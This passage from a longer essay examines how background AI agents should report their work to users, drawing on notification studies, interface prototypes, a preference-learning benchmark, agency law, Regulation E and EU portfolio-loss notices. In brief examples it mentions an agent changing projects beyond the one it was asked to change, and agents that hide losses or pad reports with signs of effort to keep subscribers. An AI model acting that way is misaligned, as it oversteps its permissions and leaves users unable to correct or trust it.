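A request not to be told about losses has to come from the user. *Jagarin* warns that an agent deployed by an institution pursues the institution's objectives, and a company might well prefer that customers hear only about successes. A user who has never changed a default setting that hides losses hasn't made that request.

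## Reporting in practice: experiments, designs and legal duties

The simple model of when to send a report used invented numbers. Experiments with phones and websites give some evidence of how people react to being told more or less, although the participants were not using background agents.

### Notifications in batches

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, recruited smartphone owners in India through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For a week, everyone received notifications as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, a batch every hour, a batch at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., or no notifications. Participants answered a survey each evening. They could still open any app to check for anything new.

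People who got notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who got them as usual. The paper's abstract says both that they felt more productive and that they reported lower productivity, but a later post about the study, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, says they felt more productive. People who got no notifications saw few of these benefits and were more anxious and more afraid of missing something.

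The analysis covered 237 people who completed at least three-quarters of the surveys. Another 108 dropped out or answered too few, though at about the same rate with changed schedules as with the usual one. With four groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about medium size or larger. It also used more than two dozen measures, so a few differences could have arisen by chance.

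In the model, batching lowers the cost of reports, c, and hardly affects the user's chance of fixing a problem, r, unless the news is urgent. With three batches a day, nobody waits more than 12 hours, which would make little difference to Maria if she had 14 days to cancel an internet contract. A monthly digest is a much bigger change, and the experiment didn't test anything like it.

The group without notifications was closest to Maria, who can open her agent's log but receives no messages. That group's anxiety may not carry over to her, because many phone notifications come from people who expect an answer, and nobody expects her to reply to an electricity payment. Fitz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 30 volunteers turned off notifications for a day. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive, but some were anxious because they couldn't respond as quickly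 as others expected.

A phone with its notifications turned off also stays silent whatever happens, unlike an agent that has promised to report failures.

### Showing people the work

Companies can also tell customers how much work a service is doing for them. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a copy of a travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Some saw the results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone saw the same flights at the same prices.

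Among those who waited, people who could watch the search rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, and people who saw only the bar rated it 4.96, even though the flights were no better. The difference is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The rating measured perceived value by combining answers about the quality of the service, whether people would want to use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve of it.

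In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival websites, one that gave results instantly and one that took 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

A monthly message saying that the agent had checked for car-seat recalls 30 times could therefore make Maria value the agent more without making her child any safer. If she enjoyed reading the message, a hedonist would count that pleasure as part of v, the report's other value. But the message could lead her to keep paying $240 a year for an agent that saves her $100. A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to send such messages. Maria would benefit more from learning that she pays $58 for internet and that another company offers the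 same speed for $50.

Showing the work doesn't always raise perceived value. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Bother Me Again?* that in Buell and Norton's experiments, doing so lowered perceived value when the outcome was poor. They also describe an earlier study in which an in-car assistant seemed faster and more trustworthy when it gave an update at each step than when it stayed silent.

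People in these studies were waiting for a result. A user who learns on Sunday what an agent did on Wednesday has not been waiting, so a list of steps may have less effect on them. However, Buell and Norton cite research suggesting that people judge a service's quality by how long it takes when they find the outcome hard to evaluate. Travellers can at least compare flights, but few people know what a good negotiator would have achieved with their internet provider, so signs of effort might influence them more.

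When people do the work, transparency can improve the result. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2015) found that employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to make an effort. This may not carry over to an AI agent, and Maria shouldn't count on getting a lower price because she is watching.

### A task the user can return to

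In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity, and several interviewees wanted a record they could review afterwards. One of them had asked an agent to change a single project but given it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. A record can help users find and correct such mistakes, although Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss errors even when they check.

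*Calm Agent* by Jin and colleagues proposes a way for users to return to a task without reading through old messages. At any time, they can *delegate* by stating or revising a goal in words, *adjust* the task with a control such as a pause button, or *check* its current state without giving an instruction. All three use the same stored record of the goal, its constraints, the current state, the available actions and the history.

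If the agent needs an answer, it attaches its question to the task. In the team's desktop prototype, Orvlet, each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen and fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. The agent's questions also appear there and stay until the user reads or dismisses them, but they don't take over the keyboard.

Suppose the archive asks whether visitors may copy the photographs. In an ordinary chat, the question could get buried under weeks of other messages. In a system like Orvlet, it would stay with the photographs, and Maria could answer it in a few seconds when she next looked. This keeps her in control without demanding much of her attention. It works less well for news with a deadline, such as the ring that Henry could collect only until Friday. Jin and colleagues suggest stronger signals for urgent decisions, but leave open how to coordinate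 them when several tasks need attention at once.

They built the prototype but report no user tests. Their examples include playing background music and comparing share prices, which people do while sitting at a computer. Maria's tasks last for months, and she might not open the program at all.

Jin and colleagues also point out that someone who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily prefer silence. An agent therefore shouldn't conclude from Maria's unopened log that she never wants to hear about the photographs.

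### Remembering what users want to hear

*Why Bother Me Again?* defines 14 ways people's preferences about an assistant can differ. One of them, process visibility, has three settings. The table applies them to the photographs, with invented messages.

| Setting | What the agent includes | Message to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Only the result | The archive has accepted the photographs. |
| Bookend | An opening sentence, the result and a closing sentence | You asked me to offer the photographs to the archive. It has accepted them. The task is complete. |
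| Full narration | One sentence for each action, the result and a closing sentence | I found the archive's address. I wrote to the archivist. I sent the scans. The archive has accepted the photographs. The task is complete. |

Even the silent setting gives the user the result, so none of the three settings produces an unseen completion. A separate preference, proactive outreach, covers whether the agent contacts the user when no request is active. Its low setting is closer to Maria's arrangement, because the agent says nothing when something relevant happens and the user finds out on their own.

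Research on people suggests that no single setting would suit everyone. Li and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Suzanne Miller in which students taking a test could check a light that showed how well they were doing. Most of those who tended to seek information under threat said the light comforted them. About half of those who tended not to seek it said the light made them tense or broke their concentration. Li and colleagues expect information seekers to prefer full narration and the others to prefer silence, but they don't test this.

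One experiment tested whether agents can learn such preferences, using four simulated users. A language model played the users, who were renamed characters based on *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user went through 99 sessions covering four months of imagined life. The users never named the settings they wanted, so the agent had to infer them from the users' reactions.

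Random choice would have picked the right setting 45.2% of the time. Across four language models, agents with no memory of earlier sessions picked it 49.6% of the time on average. Agents that read a file of notes before each decision reached 59.2%, but those that searched their memory for relevant passages did no better than agents without memory. When given the right setting, agents almost always selected it.

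In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. Three memory systems had stored the objection but failed to retrieve it when the agent next had to decide whether to contact the user, and the agent chose to do so. A similar failure could lead Henry's agent to write to him about his late wife's clothes, even though his request for silence was in its memory.

Agents with a file of notes made a different mistake, applying a user's work preference at home or the reverse in 26.9% of the cases where the user wanted different things in the two settings. Similarly, Henry's agent might not tell him about his unpaid bills because he had asked it not to mention the clothes.

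A fixed setting would avoid some of these mistakes, but the agent also has to follow it. For five settings, including short replies and leaving out reasons, an AI judge rated agents that had chosen the correct setting as following it well in only 60% of cases.

These results describe how agents behave towards simulated users. Two human annotators checked a sample of those users' reactions and confirmed that nearly all conveyed the intended preference. But the benchmark can't show whether real users are better off when an agent remembers how much they want to hear.

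### Users who choose not to look

A request for silence is safer when the program enforces it than when the agent is only instructed to follow it. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source AI companion and assistant projects and found both arrangements. One assistant's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. One companion sends whatever the language model writes to the user's phone, unless the model outputs a specific marker for staying silent. An error in the second system could easily interrupt the silence Henry asked for.

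Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. Some chose not to look at everything their companions did. One worked hard to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her seeing the letters. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but stepped in when it revealed her occupation in a forum post.

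Feng and colleagues propose a principle they call protective visibility. Under it, users shouldn't have to review what an agent writes for itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them, including what it has inferred and what it actually deletes when they ask it to forget something. They should also be able to inspect and correct any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else.

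In Maria's case, the principle covers the bill payments, the new internet plan, the cancelled subscription and the letter to the archive. It also covers any note in which the agent concluded that she doesn't care about her newspaper. That note may matter more than the payments, because she could correct it before the agent acted on it.

Protective visibility lets users stay in control, but it doesn't ensure that they know what is happening. A complete record of his credit card payments wouldn't have helped Sam unless he had opened it.

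The principle is only a proposal. The ten participants were women aged 19 to 37 recruited through one social media platform, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. Some chose not to look because they wanted to respect their companion's privacy. Maria doesn't look at her log because she is busy, so their reasons are weak evidence of what she would want.

### What the law expects of human delegates

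Courts have had to decide what lawyers, brokers and relatives must report when they handle other people's affairs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarises the American common law on this. Courts often rely on it, although it isn't a statute. It uses "principal" for the person who delegates and "agent" for the person who acts for them.

Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know or should know, if they have reason to think the principal would want them or if the facts are material to the agent's duties. The principal can vary this duty by saying what they want to be told. The duty doesn't apply where passing on the facts would break a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty to keep a client's secret.

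A human assistant with Maria's five tasks would have to tell her about a bad contract she could still cancel. The assistant would probably also have to tell her about the archive, because people who ask for something to be done usually want to know whether it was. She would probably not need a separate message about each electricity payment.

This duty mainly serves correction and control, but it also covers facts the principal would simply want to know. In that respect it resembles Yu's view more than the hedonist's, since it depends on whether Maria would want the news, not whether she would enjoy it. So the assistant couldn't hide the archive's refusal just to spare her feelings.

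The law would also give weight to Henry's request for silence. Whether his assistant should tell him about the ring would depend on a reasonable interpretation of that request.

Section 8.12, on property, requires an agent to keep the principal's money separate, keep accounts of what comes in and goes out, and give those accounts to the principal, unless they agree otherwise. An activity log can meet the duty to keep accounts, but if Maria never receives the log, it may not meet the duty to give them to her. Sending her a yearly statement of payments would come closer.

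Accounts partly protect principals against agents who steal from them. Maria's software has no use for her money, but the company that runs it might earn a commission by steering her towards a more expensive internet plan. A statement listing such commissions would give her a reason to compare prices herself.

Principals have another reason to want reports from human agents. Section 5.03 generally treats a principal as having notice of facts the agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. If Maria's assistant knew that a contract would renew on 1 May, Maria might be unable to plead ignorance, even if the assistant had never told her. She could then try to recover her loss from the assistant.

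These duties don't apply directly to an AI agent. A comment in the *Restatement* explains that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Maria's contract with the company behind her agent, along with consumer law, determines what the company has to tell her.

Yet under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Maria could therefore owe money under a contract she has never seen, with no human delegate who had a duty to tell her about it.

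### Notice before a payment changes

In the United States, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers to and from consumers' bank accounts, is more specific. If a recurring payment will differ from the previous one or from the amount the consumer authorised, the company collecting it or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days before the payment. Consumers can stop a payment by telling their bank at least three business days before it is due, so the notice usually gives them several days to act.

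Consumers have a right to notice of every change, but the company or bank may let them choose to hear only about larger ones. Maria could ask for a notice only if her electricity bill fell outside $70 to $110. She would then hear about a $140 bill in time to question it, without being interrupted by her usual bills of about $90.

A background agent could easily copy this rule, but a gradual loss can go unnoticed if it stays within the range. The 4% rise in electricity use that Sexton found would raise Maria's average bill only to $93.60, well within her range.

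For regular deposits such as wages, Regulation E generally gives the bank three options. It can tell the customer within two business days that the money has arrived, tell them within two business days of the due date that it hasn't, or provide a phone line they can call to find out. The first option resembles a report of success, the second resembles a report only of failure, and the third resembles the *check* that Jin and colleagues propose.

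Reporting only failures works well for wages because the bank knows when to expect the money. It is harder to apply to the photographs because, if the archive never answers, no particular day marks the failure. The agent would have to choose a date, perhaps by promising to tell Maria if it had heard nothing by the end of June.

Regulation E may not protect people whose agents make a separate payment for each bill, because its rule on changing amounts applies to payments that the consumer has authorised to recur. It also doesn't cover credit card payments. Still, it shows that a law can require notice while letting people decide how much notice they want.

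### A required report that may do harm

Some required reports contain news that the recipient can't do much about. From January 2018, EU rules required investment firms managing a client's portfolio to tell the client when its value had fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, usually three months, and again at each further 10%. The firm had to do so by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crossed the threshold.

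Suppose a client named Ruth starts a quarter with a £50,000 portfolio and gets notices when it falls to £45,000, £40,000 and £35,000. If the third notice frightens her into selling and the portfolio would have recovered fully, she loses £15,000 compared with doing nothing. But if she needs the money next month and can't afford another fall, selling may be wise, and the same notice could help her.

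The United Kingdom had the same rule when markets fell sharply at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 its Financial Conduct Authority said it would not act against firms that stopped sending these notices to ordinary clients after the first one in a reporting period, as long as they gave general updates. Firms could stop sending them to professional clients altogether. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that professional clients would receive such reports only if they asked.

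These decisions don't prove that the notices made clients sell. Sending thousands of notices during a crash also burdens firms, and professional clients can follow their investments without them. But the case shows why a large loss alone doesn't justify a report. Ruth may be unable to avoid any of the loss, and a report might lead her to make it worse.

The 10% threshold can also miss a serious loss, because the calculation starts again each quarter. If Ruth's portfolio fell by 9% in each of four quarters, it would shrink from £50,000 to about £34,300 without triggering a notice. She could still see the decline by reading her regular statements.

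Most of Maria's tasks differ from Ruth's investments. A fall in the market usually isn't the manager's mistake, and the client can't reverse it. If an agent signs a bad contract, the user can often still cancel it and can learn something about the agent from the mistake. That investors might panic is therefore a poor reason to hide an agent's errors.

It matters more for an agent that manages savings. Before her portfolio falls, the agent could ask Ruth when she will need the money and how often she wants to hear about ordinary losses. If she won't need it for twenty years, she might choose a quarterly digest. But if the portfolio fell because the agent had bought shares she told it to avoid, she would need to know at once, even if the loss was only 2%.
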